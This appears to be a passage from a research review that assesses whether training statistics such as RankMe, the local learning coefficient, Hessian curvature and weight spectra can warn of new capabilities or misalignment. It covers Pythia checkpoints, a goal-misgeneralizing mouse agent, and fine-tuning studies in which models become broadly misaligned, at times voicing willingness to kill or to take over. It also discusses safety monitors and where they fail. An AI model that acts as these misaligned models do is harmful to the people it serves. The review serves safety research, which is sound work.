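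The method couldn't have found the longest leads credited to RankMe either. Its limit is 20 checkpoints, and in the smallest model more than 100 separate the collapse in rank from the onset of three-digit addition. An appendix shows that Billa computed the RankMe rates with a different rule, which requires the rank to collapse and recover before the onset. The LLC results are stated as lags, which suggests that they came from the matching method. If so, the top and bottom of the ranking were tested under different rules, which explains part of the gap between them.

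The LLC moved at the same checkpoint as behaviour in 23 of 24 cases and later in the other. This agrees with Hoogland and colleagues, who found that most stages in the LLC curve coincided with changes in a model's structure or behaviour. But Billa used the same settings throughout, with 500 sampling steps, the first 100 discarded, and a pull of γ = 10,000 towards the starting weights. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used 4,000 steps and a pull of 0.01, after testing a range of settings to find ones where the estimate no longer depended on the step size.

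The pull matters because it makes the estimate depend on curvature. If γ is much larger than nβh, a direction with curvature h contributes about nβh/2γ, and adding up the directions gives a multiple of the Hessian's trace. With a strong enough pull, the estimate therefore measures average curvature instead of the LLC. Billa repeated the estimate five times at three checkpoints and found that it varied by less than 5 percent, but this doesn't show that it measures the LLC. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) recommends measuring at several scales around the weights, because a single scale can't show which features persist. The 0 of 24 result is good evidence against this LLC monitor, but weaker evidence against the LLC itself.

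The Hessian had a different disadvantage because Billa computed it on the loss over all the data, so its largest eigenvalue could miss a change in one task. Suppose a model learns eight tasks whose losses curve along separate directions, and the total loss is their average. A task with curvature 80 contributes 10 to the overall Hessian. If another task's curvature doubles from 16 to 32, its contribution rises from 2 to 4, but the largest eigenvalue stays at 10. RankMe avoided this problem because it was measured on one task at a time.

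Billa's later expansion of the study, *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, adds a sixth model and computes the Hessian separately for each task, which takes about one second per checkpoint with fewer Lanczos steps. In the smallest model, the lead rate for the gradients of single examples fell to 38 percent, while the rates for the Hessian and the gradient covariance both reached 100 percent. Billa still regards RankMe as the only reliable precursor because the other two are too noisy. That may be right, but the original ranking, which put representations ahead of curvature, seems to have depended a good deal on which statistics were computed separately for each task.

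### Predicting which skill comes next

A useful monitor would also show which skill the model will learn next. Billa compared pairs of tasks in the same model to check whether their lowest RankMe values predicted which one the model would learn first, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Pairs of tasks | February version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| One easy, one hard | 88% | 93% (65 of 70) |
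| Both hard | 78% | 69% (9 of 13) |
| Both easy | 27% | 52% (23 of 44) |
| Order reverses between model sizes | 26% | 26% (9 of 35) |

Adding up the first three rows of the revised version gives 97 correct predictions out of 127, or 76 percent. That looks respectable until one compares it with a rule that puts easy tasks before hard ones and tosses a coin otherwise. The rule would get all 70 mixed pairs right and about half of the other 57, for an average of 78 percent. (It does have an unfair advantage, because Billa drew the line between easy and hard after seeing the onsets.)

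A rank correlation hides the problem in the same way. Suppose a statistic separates the five easy tasks from the three hard ones but orders the tasks within each group at random. Its average rank correlation with the true order is 0.71. If it reverses the order within each group, the correlation is still 0.43. A researcher who saw only the correlation could conclude that the statistic predicts when skills appear.

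The pairs that change order between models are the hardest test, because task difficulty alone can't explain them. For example, the smallest model learned top-level modular arithmetic before addition, while the next larger one learned addition first. But the lowest rank was smaller for modular arithmetic than for addition at every size, so it predicts the same order each time. This is probably why the score is below chance. The lowest rank seems to depend mostly on the task and little on the particular model.

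Billa tried 13 measures in all, including the speed of the recovery and the alignment of gradients between tasks. None led in more than 69 percent of cases across all tasks and model sizes.

### The test on Pythia

Billa then studied three models from Pythia, a family of public language models with checkpoints from throughout training. Billa used all 154 checkpoints for the models with 160 million and 410 million weights. For the model with 2.8 billion weights, the first two versions of the study used 17 checkpoints between steps 50,000 and 80,000. Billa used seven small sets of text, covering grammar, analogies, arithmetic, learning from examples in the prompt, facts, logical deduction and general text.

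The early collapse recurred in the two smaller models, where RankMe fell by 50 to 90 percent within the first 256 steps on all seven sets, then partly recovered. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* reports the same initial collapse in Pythia and in another model family, OLMo, so this part of the result looks reliable.

The lead didn't recur in the 160-million-weight model, where RankMe changed after behaviour, and in the 410-million-weight model the order varied from one set to another. Arithmetic was a poor test at these sizes, because *Pythia* (2023) found that models with fewer than a billion weights did badly at it even late in training.

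The 2.8-billion-parameter model allowed a better test because, according to Billa, its arithmetic improves markedly near step 65,000, which gives a known place to look for a signal. RankMe on the arithmetic examples was drifting downward at the time, as it was on other text, and did nothing distinctive around step 65,000. On the sets for analogies, deduction and learning from the prompt, it dropped between steps 58,000 and 60,000. An alarm based on all seven sets might have gone off then, and someone who knew about the arithmetic improvement could have mistaken it for a warning 5,000 steps ahead.

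Billa's explanation is that the small models trained on the tasks whose rank was measured, while Pythia trained on mixed text in which tasks have no clear boundaries. The test sets were also small, with 16 to 200 examples each. Both points are fair, but real language models train on mixed text. *TRACE for Tracking the Emergence of Semantic Representations in Transformers* (2025) also found that changes in curvature and in the dimension of a model's representations coincided with gains in accuracy instead of preceding them.

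The expanded version reports one positive result. Using 72 checkpoints from across all of training, Billa found that a change in RankMe preceded the 2.8-billion-parameter model's improvement on logical deduction by about 49,000 steps, but RankMe gave no early signal on the easy sets. Billa concludes that the signal appears when a task is hard for the model, as in the small transformers. The finding rests on one task in one model, measured with 26 prompts. The model's accuracy at the end of training (step 143,000) was 50 percent, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points because there were so few prompts.

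## Checkpoint studies of language-model pretraining

Billa could decide when to save checkpoints of the small transformers, but had to use Pythia's as published. Most of the evidence about real language models likewise comes from checkpoints that someone else published from a single training run, so researchers can't change when a skill appears or repeat the run without that skill.

### What public checkpoints can show

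*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) explains that each Pythia model has checkpoints at step 0, at every power of two up to step 512, and then every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the later checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart. The induction heads that Olsson and colleagues studied formed within about 2.5 billion tokens, so such a transition can fit between two or three checkpoints.

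Induction heads rely on other attention heads that attend to the previous token, and this behaviour develops largely between steps 512 and 1,000, where Pythia has no checkpoints. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) measured it in the Pythia models with 160 and 410 million weights, and in both the score rose from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000. If a statistic also changed between those two steps, the checkpoints can't show which change came first. They do show that two statistics of the attention weights lagged behind the behaviour, because both kept changing long after it had appeared.

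Many studies use even fewer checkpoints. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares the order in which several model families acquire skills, using checkpoints roughly 20 billion tokens apart. At that spacing, induction heads form entirely between the first and second checkpoints.

Checkpoints also don't contain the individual weight updates. *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the difference between neighbouring checkpoints as a substitute, but for most of a Pythia run each difference is the sum of 1,000 updates. Xu's statistic, which compares 20 consecutive updates, therefore can't be computed from these checkpoints.

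*Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) found that, in the Pythia files it used, the 2.8-billion-weight model has identical weights at steps 16,000, 64,000 and 143,000. At least two of the three labels must be wrong, so a curve through these points would show jumps that never happened in training. Billa placed this model's improvement in arithmetic near step 65,000, close to the affected file for step 64,000, so someone should check whether the improvement is real.

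The Pythia models were all trained on the same text in the same order, so finding the same change in several of them is limited confirmation. A change at the same step in five models could come from that text or from the learning-rate schedule. Pythia also has no run in which a given skill was impossible to learn, so nobody can measure a false positive rate.

*The Ignition Index* (2026) illustrates how easily a single run can suggest a precursor. In Pythia-410M, an index based on probes of the model's layers rose by 67 percent at step 256, long before induction heads formed, which the paper dates to about step 2,000. The same analysis found no significant change in Pythia-1.4B, although models of that size also form induction heads.

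Establishing causes requires new training runs. Barez and colleagues point out that deleting an induction head from a finished model shows only that the finished model depends on it. Olsson and colleagues got better evidence by changing the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily. This change made the transition come earlier in deeper models and gave one-layer models an ability to learn from context that they otherwise never develop.

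### Three phases in the activations

The best-known checkpoint study of activation spectra is *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, by Li, Agrawal and colleagues. They examined Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights and two OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion, which trained on about 4 trillion tokens. At each checkpoint, they ran 15,000 web texts through the model, collected the final layer's activations at the last token of each text, and computed RankMe from the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. They also measured how fast the eigenvalues decay, by fitting λᵢ ∝ i^(−a), where i is an eigenvalue's rank in order of size. A larger a means that fewer directions dominate. (It corresponds to a tail exponent of 1 + 1/a, so a = 1 is equivalent to α = 2.)

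The loss fell almost steadily, but RankMe went down, up and down again.

| Phase | RankMe | What happened at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | falls sharply | the learning rate rises to its full value |
| Entropy-seeking | grows two- to threefold | the model increasingly matches the statistics of short word sequences |
| Compression-seeking | falls | accuracy on factual questions rises |

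Li and colleagues measured the match with short sequences by computing the rank correlation between the model's probabilities and those of a simple predictor. The predictor finds the longest run of preceding words that also occurs in the training data and predicts whatever usually followed it there. In Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion weights, the correlation peaked near the end of the entropy-seeking phase and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose steeply at about the time the correlation levelled off. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved throughout both phases.

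The peak in RankMe may come too late to warn that factual question answering is about to improve. One can recognize a peak only after the rank has been falling for a while, and accuracy may already be rising by then. Li and colleagues report that the changes coincide, not that one leads the other, and they describe their findings as primarily correlational. Rank can also fall more than once, as OLMo-2 7B showed signs of further expansion and compression late in training.

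Their own toy model raises a more serious problem. It consists of a linear feature extractor and a linear classifier and can't answer questions, yet it goes through the same three phases. The phases require only that some classes be much more common than others and that there be fewer features than classes. Language models meet both conditions, because some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the number of activation dimensions. The toy model first separates the common classes, then expands its representation to predict them more confidently. It has no spare dimensions left for the rare classes, so it reuses the dominant directions and the rank falls. If either condition is missing, the rank rises and levels off. The phases can therefore occur without any new skill, and a monitor that detected them might be detecting only the uneven frequencies of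 tokens.

RankMe may also be most sensitive to directions that matter little for accuracy. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten largest directions of Pythia-1B's activations, accuracy on SciQ fell from 84 to 23 percent, about chance level. Removing the largest directions made little difference. They take this as support for statistics that use the whole spectrum. But this form of RankMe gives the most weight to the largest directions, so a change in the many small directions that SciQ depends on might barely affect it.

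*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* found the same sequence in Pythia-1.4B using a different measure of the activations' dimension, which dropped sharply, recovered and fell again late in training. This agreement makes the pattern more credible, though the result comes from the same family of models.

Li and colleagues also followed an 8-billion-weight model, Tülu 3.1, through three stages of training after pretraining. RankMe rose as the model learned from example answers and again as it learned from pairs of better and worse answers, then fell during reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. After 2,400 steps of this last stage, the model was more likely than before to solve a competition maths problem within 16 attempts, but less likely to solve it within 256. It had become better at finding some solutions but tried a narrower range.

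In another experiment, they fine-tuned different pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B on the same set of conversations. Later checkpoints reached a lower loss on similar conversations but a higher loss on a different set. RankMe was higher at the later checkpoints, but those checkpoints had also seen more text, so the experiment can't show whether a high RankMe itself is a warning of poor generalization. The direction of change in RankMe also doesn't have a fixed meaning, since a fall accompanied better factual answers during pretraining and less varied solutions during reinforcement learning.

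### Weight spectra settle early

The weights of language models develop heavy tails very early. *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, examined Pythia models with 19 million to 1.3 billion weights every 1,000 training steps. In the MLP layers, which process each token separately between the attention layers, the singular values had formed a power-law shape by the first checkpoint after initialization and changed relatively little afterwards.

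The attention output matrices kept a nearly random spectrum throughout training. In some layers, the query, key and value matrices developed a few very large singular values that kept growing until late in the run. The layers where this happened varied with model size.

Conjecture also plotted the distribution of individual weights, as distinct from singular values. It changed from a bell curve to a heavier-tailed shape within a few thousand steps in the MLP layers, and around step 20,000 in the query, key and value matrices. Several other quantities also shifted at about step 20,000 in models of different sizes, and Conjecture suspected that the learning-rate schedule was the cause.

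*The Stability of Singular Distribution* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the settling more precisely. The team trained two GPT-2 models, with 124 and 355 million weights, and two LLaMA models, with 0.5 and 2 billion. At each stage, they compared the weight matrices and their singular values with those of the finished model, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. The similarity of the singular values came close to 1 early in training, while the weights were still far from their final state.

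A network can learn a great deal by rotating the singular directions of its weight matrices, without changing any statistic of the singular values. For example, the 2 × 2 diagonal matrices with diagonal entries (3, 1) and (1, 3) have the same singular values, and therefore the same condition number, α and every version of rank. But the first matrix mainly stretches the horizontal direction and the second the vertical, and the cosine similarity of their entries is only 0.6.

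Zhang and colleagues also divided the singular values by their sum and tracked how much this normalized spectrum changed between successive measurements. In GPT-2 Small, the change peaked at about 0.01 during the first 1,000 steps, while the validation loss fell from about 10 to 4. The change then dropped to about 0.0001 as the loss entered its long, slow decline. The spectra of the other three models also settled at about the time their loss began to fall more slowly.

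Part of this settling follows almost automatically from the growth of the weights. If a matrix grows tenfold while updates stay the same size, each update is a tenth as large relative to the matrix, so it changes the normalized singular values a tenth as much. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for a one-layer transformer, where the possible change is proportional to the learning rate divided by the size of the weights. The proof assumes that the weights keep growing, but Conjecture found that the MLP weights in Pythia grew, peaked and then usually shrank, so the theorem doesn't fully explain the settling there.

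In experiments, the optimizer's settings strongly affect how fast the spectrum changes. When Zhang and colleagues cut the learning rate of GPT-2 Small tenfold at steps 10,200 and 15,300, the rate of change fell sharply each time and the loss began to fall again. These cuts would have set off an alarm based on the rate of change. The rate also does not indicate whether a model is better or worse. With weight decay, the spectrum of the 0.5-billion-weight LLaMA changed faster and the final loss was lower. With the Muon optimizer, the spectrum of GPT-2 Small changed about ten times more slowly than with Adam, and the loss was also lower. Zhang and colleagues describe the rate of change as a sign that a model has entered the slow phase, not as a measure of performance.

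Effective rank and α depend only on the normalized singular values, so they can change little once the spectrum has settled, which limits their use as early warnings. If the spectrum settles by step 1,000 of a 20,000-step run, 95 percent of training remains. Skills that appear at steps 5,000 and 15,000 would both follow the same early change, so that change couldn't indicate when either would appear. Late changes in rank are much larger in grokking experiments, so those experiments are a poor guide to how rank changes late in pretraining.

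The settled spectrum could still contain a useful signal, because cosine similarity changes little when one singular value becomes an outlier. In a 1,000 × 1,000 random matrix, raising the largest singular value from 2 to 6 leaves the similarity between the old and new spectra at 0.992, though the outlier would be obvious in a plot of the individual singular values. The growing outliers that Conjecture saw in some attention layers are therefore better candidates for a late signal than α or effective rank, but nobody has linked them to particular skills.

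The singular directions are another candidate. Conjecture listed the tokens most closely associated with each direction and found that the lists came to resemble their final versions only late in training, with the change speeding up towards the end. Those final versions don't exist while a model is still training, so a live monitor would need another way to distinguish meaningful rotation of the directions from drift.

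### Stages in the local learning coefficient

The LLC can keep changing after the singular values have settled, because it depends on the shape of the loss around the weights. Hoogland and colleagues divided the training of their two-layer language model into five stages, using the plateaus and turning points of the LLC curve. They then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and structure within each stage.

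| Stage | Steps | Main change found |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | the model predicts the next token from the current one alone |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | it learns common short sequences and starts to use word position |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | previous-token heads begin to form, and the LLC falls |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | induction heads form, and the model makes better use of earlier text |
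| LM5 | from 17,000 | none |

The first four stages appeared in all five runs, each of which used a different random seed. The fifth stage, LM5, is less certain because it split into further stages in three of the runs, and the estimates were noisy by then. A follow-up, *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), still lists the main changes in LM5 as undetermined.

The match between stages and changes is somewhat weaker evidence than the table suggests. The stages cover the whole run, so any change must fall within one of them, and LM4 alone lasts 8,500 steps. The researchers also chose what to measure while trying to explain the stages. The most convincing matches are at the boundaries between stages. For example, the model came closest to predicting from the current token alone at around step 900, where LM1 ends.

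It is unclear whether anyone could have identified a boundary before the behaviour changed. Smoothing the LLC curve uses measurements from both sides of each point, so the published dates depend on data that a live monitor wouldn't have yet. A plateau followed by a further rise is especially hard to recognize, because it looks like a plateau only once the curve has begun to climb again.

The best opportunity for an early warning is the LLC's peak at step 6,500. The LLC then fell for 2,000 steps before LM4, the stage in which the induction heads formed, so a monitor that detected the fall within those steps would have raised an alarm before the new behaviour. But attention to previous tokens had already begun to rise during LM2, and a falling LLC doesn't indicate that induction heads will form. The theory doesn't help interpret the fall, because it describes transitions in which the LLC rises,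 and Hoogland and colleagues regard the falls as an open problem.

The researchers did find one clear precursor, in the attention weights rather than the LLC. During LM2, the heads that would later form an induction circuit began to read from and write to the same directions, before any measurable change in their attention or the model's outputs. Using this as an early warning would require knowing which pairs of heads to watch, and the researchers had identified those pairs from their later behaviour.

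The second model in the study, a transformer with about 50,000 weights, is closer to a case of generalization going wrong. It learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its prompt. After step 40,000, the LLC fell and the model kept improving on typical prompts but got worse on prompts with unusually large numbers. Many weights in its final normalization layer went to zero, so the output depended on only a few internal dimensions. Changes to many other weights then had no effect on the loss, which may explain part of the fall in the LLC.

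A test on typical prompts would have missed this deterioration. The LLC began to fall at about the time the deterioration started, though the start of the stage was also visible in the loss. The two curvature measures, the trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, revealed only one of the four stage boundaries in this model and moved in the opposite direction to the LLC for part of the run.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) has since estimated the LLC in much larger models, the Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, and compared it with how coarsely the weights can be rounded before the loss rises by a set amount. Apart from a few excluded points, the relationship was nearly linear, with an R² of at least 0.98. This is good evidence that the estimates reflect a real form of complexity at that scale. But the study uses only checkpoints from step 2,000 to step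 90,000, leaving out later ones because training appeared unstable. The Pythia models have largely formed their induction heads by step 2,000, so the study can't show whether the LLC of a large model changes before this transition, which is the best-studied one.

### Predicting efficiency from early activations

Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026), in *Spectral Lens*, come closest to a real forecast from spectra during pretraining. They trained many language models with 12, 36 and 48 layers, the largest with 3.57 billion weights. Within each family, they varied the batch size and tuned the learning rate for each batch size. They asked whether the activation spectrum early in training could predict how many tokens a run would need to reach a target loss (3.2 for most of the 12-layer models).

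Their statistic is the decay rate a, fitted to the middle or lower part of the spectrum, such as the 100th to 200th largest eigenvalues. Slower decay went with fewer tokens. The average rank correlation within families was 0.97 for the 12-layer models and 0.95 for the deeper ones. The signal was usually strongest about 20 percent of the way through training, so a developer could in principle choose the best batch size at that point.

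A simplified calculation suggests why this might work. Suppose a network learns each direction at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue, and two runs finish learning the first 100 directions at the same time. Counted from the start of training, reaching the 400th then takes 4^a times as long, which is about 3 times for a run with a = 0.8 and 4 times for a run with a = 1. Liu and colleagues prove a more careful version for a model of modular arithmetic.

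The high correlations come from comparing only a few batch sizes, at most six per family and four in the deeper families. A random statistic would rank four batch sizes perfectly once in 24 tries on average. The families also share most of their design, so they aren't independent tests. In three of the 12-layer families, the correlation was strongly negative at first and became positive only later, so an earlier measurement would have favoured the worst batch sizes. In the 36-layer models, only the deepest measured layer gave a consistent signal. A useful baseline would be the training loss at the same early checkpoint, which takes no extra computation.

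The forecast also ranks several runs against each other, so a single run with a decay rate of 0.9 can't be called efficient or inefficient without others from the same family. It predicts the loss, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether the early spectrum can also predict how well a model performs particular tasks.

Liu and colleagues used gradients, together with the activation spectrum, to help sort changes in model design by how they sped up learning. For each of 512 held-out texts, they computed the gradient of one attention output matrix, then took the singular values of all these gradients together. If a few values dominate, the gradients from different texts push the weights in similar directions. Giving the model separate matrices for reading and producing tokens mainly changed the activations, while restricting attention to nearby text mainly changed the gradients. This diagnosis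 is made after training. The gradient spectrum also depends on which matrix one examines, so they treat it as a complement to the activation spectrum, not a summary of the whole model.

Liu and colleagues found that runs with the same loss but different batch sizes had clearly different activation spectra, which may be their most important result for monitoring. Three runs that differed only in their random seed had almost identical spectra. The spectrum is therefore repeatable, but a normal range established at one batch size won't necessarily apply at another. They also saw the sequence of collapse, expansion and compression in small-batch runs, but its visibility depended heavily on how they aligned the measurements, so even this three-phase pattern may be hard to recognize in a run with different settings.

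## Misgeneralization and misaligned fine-tuning

Researchers have tested most of these statistics on models that were learning what their designers wanted. A safety monitor also has to detect when a model competently learns something else. There is less evidence on this, and the most encouraging evidence comes from a different method, comparing a fine-tuned model's weights with its starting weights.

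### The mouse that seeks the corner

Elliott and colleagues tested their extension of singular learning theory on a simpler environment related to CoinRun. A simulated mouse moves around an 11 × 11 grid and earns a reward for reaching the cheese. Each extra step shrinks the reward by 2 percent. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about 40 percent of episodes and in a random square in the rest.

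The mouse's behaviour changed quickly at two points, with long plateaus in between. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the LLC at each stage over 25 runs.

| Stage | What the mouse does | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 ± 6 |
| 2 | heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it lies on the way | 126 ± 47 |
| 3 | goes straight to the cheese | 329 ± 85 |

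The grid allows only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly. At each transition, the regret fell sharply while the LLC rose, as the theory predicts. The LLC therefore seems to reflect how complicated the mouse's policy is. But the two changed at the same time, so the LLC gave no warning beyond what the reward already showed. It also can't reliably identify the stage of a single run. An LLC of 200, for example, is within two standard deviations of the averages for both stage 2 and stage 3.

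The normal course of training depends on the settings too. Elliott and colleagues chose these because they produced both transitions in the largest share of runs. When each extra step reduced the reward by 1 percent instead of 2, mice trained on the same mixture of levels skipped the corner-seeking stage.

If the designer wanted the mouse to seek cheese, a mouse in stage 2 has the wrong goal, and it would keep that goal if training stopped there. In this experiment the designer could easily notice the problem, because the mouse misses the cheese in many episodes and its reward is too low.

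The case is harder when the cheese is always in the corner during training. Earlier work that Elliott and colleagues cite found that the mouse then learns to go to the corner even when the cheese is somewhere else. Going to the corner earns the full reward on every training level, so nothing pushes the mouse on to stage 3. In the free energy formula, a more complex solution takes over only if its regret is lower. A monitor designed to detect another jump in the LLC would never raise an alarm, because no later transition occurs.

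An LLC of 126 rather than 329 doesn't necessarily show that the mouse has learned the wrong goal, because the LLC depends on the levels used to compute it. If the cheese is always in the corner, weights that matter only when it is elsewhere have no effect on the regret and add nothing to the LLC, so a cheese-seeking network would also get a lower value. Computing the LLC on levels with the cheese in other places would avoid this problem, but anyone who thinks of making such levels can simply watch where the mouse goes. The published averages come from the mixed levels, so they don't show how large the difference would be if the cheese were always in the corner.

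In every run, the LLC also drifted down during stage 3, although the policy and the regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues think training was finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. In the small transformer that Hoogland and colleagues studied, however, a falling LLC came with worse answers to unusual prompts. A fall in the LLC alone therefore doesn't show whether a model has simplified harmlessly or deteriorated.

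### Emergent misalignment and when it appears

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on openly flawed data misbehaves in ways that go far beyond the flaws in that data. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model's answers to unrelated questions sometimes expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world.

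In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) examined how common this is and when it starts. They fine-tuned one copy of each of 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion weights, on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and a second copy on secure code. The models then completed 240 sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and another language model rated the completions. The secure-code copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 completed this opening with "end the friendship", while the insecure-code copy described confronting the person with a gun. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as misaligned if its insecure-code copy was rated significantly worse than its secure-code copy.

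Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both random seeds. Three more did with one seed. About one of the 23 comparisons would be significant at the 5 percent level by chance, but correcting for this removed only one of the seven positive results. The two models that became misaligned with both seeds were among the largest, so experiments on small models may be of little use for understanding the effect where it is strongest.

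For each of the seven misaligned runs, Schreiber and Goldstein found the last checkpoint at which the two copies didn't yet differ significantly. By then, the model had learned an average of 93 percent of the insecure coding skill. They conclude that misalignment emerges late, after the model learns the task.

The onset was late relative to learning the task, but not always late in the run. In both DeepSeek-V3.1 runs, the last safe checkpoint was step 8 of 40, because the model had learned the task almost immediately. In the other five runs, it was between steps 12 and 36. The real onset may have been somewhat earlier than these steps, since a test of 720 completions per model can miss a small difference.

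Given this order, a simple alarm could go off once the model has learned 90 percent of the task. It would have gone off in time in five of the seven runs. But the 16 runs that stayed aligned presumably learned the task too, so the alarm would have gone off in those as well and can't be used to predict which runs will go wrong. Stopping at that point is still a sensible precaution, because the model has already learned most of the task.

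Whether a model learns the task or becomes misaligned first also depends on the data. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, on average after only 39 percent of their progress on the task. No checkpoint reached 90 percent of the task skill without a decline in the ratings. This is probably because reckless medical advice is itself a form of the harm the ratings measure. Even with insecure code, in two runs the model had learned at most 6 percent of the task at the last checkpoint before its score on a truthfulness test dropped significantly.

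In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied the training loss, the easiest signal to obtain. They fine-tuned Qwen models with 32 billion weights, and some copies of Microsoft's Phi-4, on narrow datasets such as risky financial advice. In most cases, a lower loss on the narrow data went with more misaligned answers elsewhere. Misalignment rose roughly in proportion to the drop in the logarithm of the loss, so cutting the loss from 0.2 to 0.1 would add about as much misalignment as cutting it from 2 to 1. This may be why misbehaviour can keep growing after a model seems to have finished learning the task.

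They also varied the learning-rate schedule for one model and dataset, looking for runs that learned the task equally well but stayed better aligned, and found no meaningful differences. If that holds more widely, a spectral statistic is worth computing only if it gives a better warning than the training loss. The loss itself gives little warning, because in some runs it dropped quickly and then levelled off, and a model trained on secure code also reaches a low loss.

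The original model's activations on each test question can be measured before fine-tuning begins. Predictions based on them accounted for 20 to 50 percent of the variation between questions in how harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were. This could help in choosing which questions to ask, but it doesn't show whether or when a given run will go wrong.

### What is known about the weights

Few researchers have measured weight spectra, gradient norms or curvature while models become misaligned during training. Hennick and Corlouer's covariance statistic rose before emergent misalignment, but it describes losses on individual examples rather than any of these quantities. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) follows models through repeated cycles of harmful and corrective fine-tuning. It uses cosine similarity between checkpoints to look for abrupt changes of direction, and leaves the link between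 gradient norms and behaviour to later experiments.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, give a theoretical reason why curvature could matter even when the fine-tuning data is harmless. They assume that safe behaviour depends on a few directions in weight space, along which small movements do a lot of damage. At first, the fine-tuning gradient has no component along these directions. But as the weights move, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss gives the gradient a component along a sensitive direction, which grows in proportion to the elapsed time t. The weights' displacement in that direction therefore grows as t². Near the optimum, the damage is proportional to the square of the displacement, so it grows as t⁴.

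If a run follows this law throughout, the damage is 1/10,000 of its final size after a tenth of the run and 1/16 at the halfway point, so behavioural tests would find almost nothing for a long time. The displacement would be easier to detect because it reaches a quarter of its final size by the halfway point.

However, measuring the displacement requires knowing the sensitive directions, and finding them requires the original model and a set of examples of safe behaviour. Sharpness can't replace this measurement, because the relevant curvature is the part that links the fine-tuning task to those directions, and that part needn't affect the largest eigenvalue. The t⁴ law also covers only early training and assumes that the original model is already optimal on the safety examples. Because t⁴ grows smoothly, the apparent onset depends entirely on the chosen threshold.

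*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) is the closest thing to a spectral study of misaligned models. Paul made 38 variants of a 3-billion-weight Llama model with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weight matrices and adds a trainable low-rank matrix to some of them. The added matrices had rank 8, so each had at most eight nonzero singular values. Paul trained ten healthy variants on good example answers and another 14 on pairs of answers with the preferences reversed, eight to prefer harmful answers and six to prefer unhelpful ones.

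A preliminary experiment showed how badly summary numbers can fail. After 600 steps of training on reversed preferences, the size, effective rank and stable rank of the weight changes were all within 4 percent of the healthy average, although the model's behaviour had diverged the most. A classifier that looked at each layer separately could still tell the models apart. In the main experiment, the classifier relied mostly on the singular directions. Their average coefficient was ten times that of the rank and entropy measures and 30 times that of the measures of size. (Paul contradicts himself on how much the rank measures can do alone. The methods describe them as unable to separate the two harmful objectives in a pilot, but the results show them doing so perfectly on its six models.)

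The classifier separated healthy from harmful variants without error on 11 test models, but all the healthy variants were trained on example answers and none on ordinary preference pairs. The classifier may therefore have detected the training method instead of the harm. When Paul applied it to variants made by a different method, meant to weaken the model's refusals, it rated all of them healthier than every variant trained on reversed preferences. Those variants produced only gibberish, so this isn't a clean test either.

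Across 24 of the models, the classifier's scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often the model complied with harmful requests. This mostly reflects the gap between the two groups. Among the variants trained to prefer harmful answers, the size of the weight change correlated almost perfectly with compliance, but both grew with the number of training steps. Paul leaves open whether the signal appears before the behaviour changes.

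One result suggests that the direction of weight updates can reveal misalignment during training. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger detected emergent misalignment in 2025 by comparing this direction with a known misalignment direction, without having to test the model's behaviour. The evidence covers only models of about 7 billion weights.

### Watching what fine-tuning changed

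Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, don't need to know a misalignment direction in advance. They subtract the base model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model and break the difference into its singular directions:

ΔW = W_tuned − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term links an input direction v to an output direction u, with strength σ. Suppose fine-tuning changes a 2 × 2 matrix by

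| | |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 |

This change has one nonzero singular value, 1, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and u = (0, 1). The input (0.6, 0.8) produces an extra output of (0, 1), while the perpendicular input (0.8, −0.6) produces no extra output. Unusual activity along u is therefore a sign that an input has triggered something the model learned in fine-tuning. The singular value would still be 1 if u and v pointed in other directions, so we can't tell from it which inputs the change affects or what it adds to the output.

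Zhong and Raghunathan take the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices per layer. While the model handles ordinary requests, a program records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the model's activations and each direction. If a new request produces a similarity outside the recorded range for any direction, the program flags the request and widens the range.

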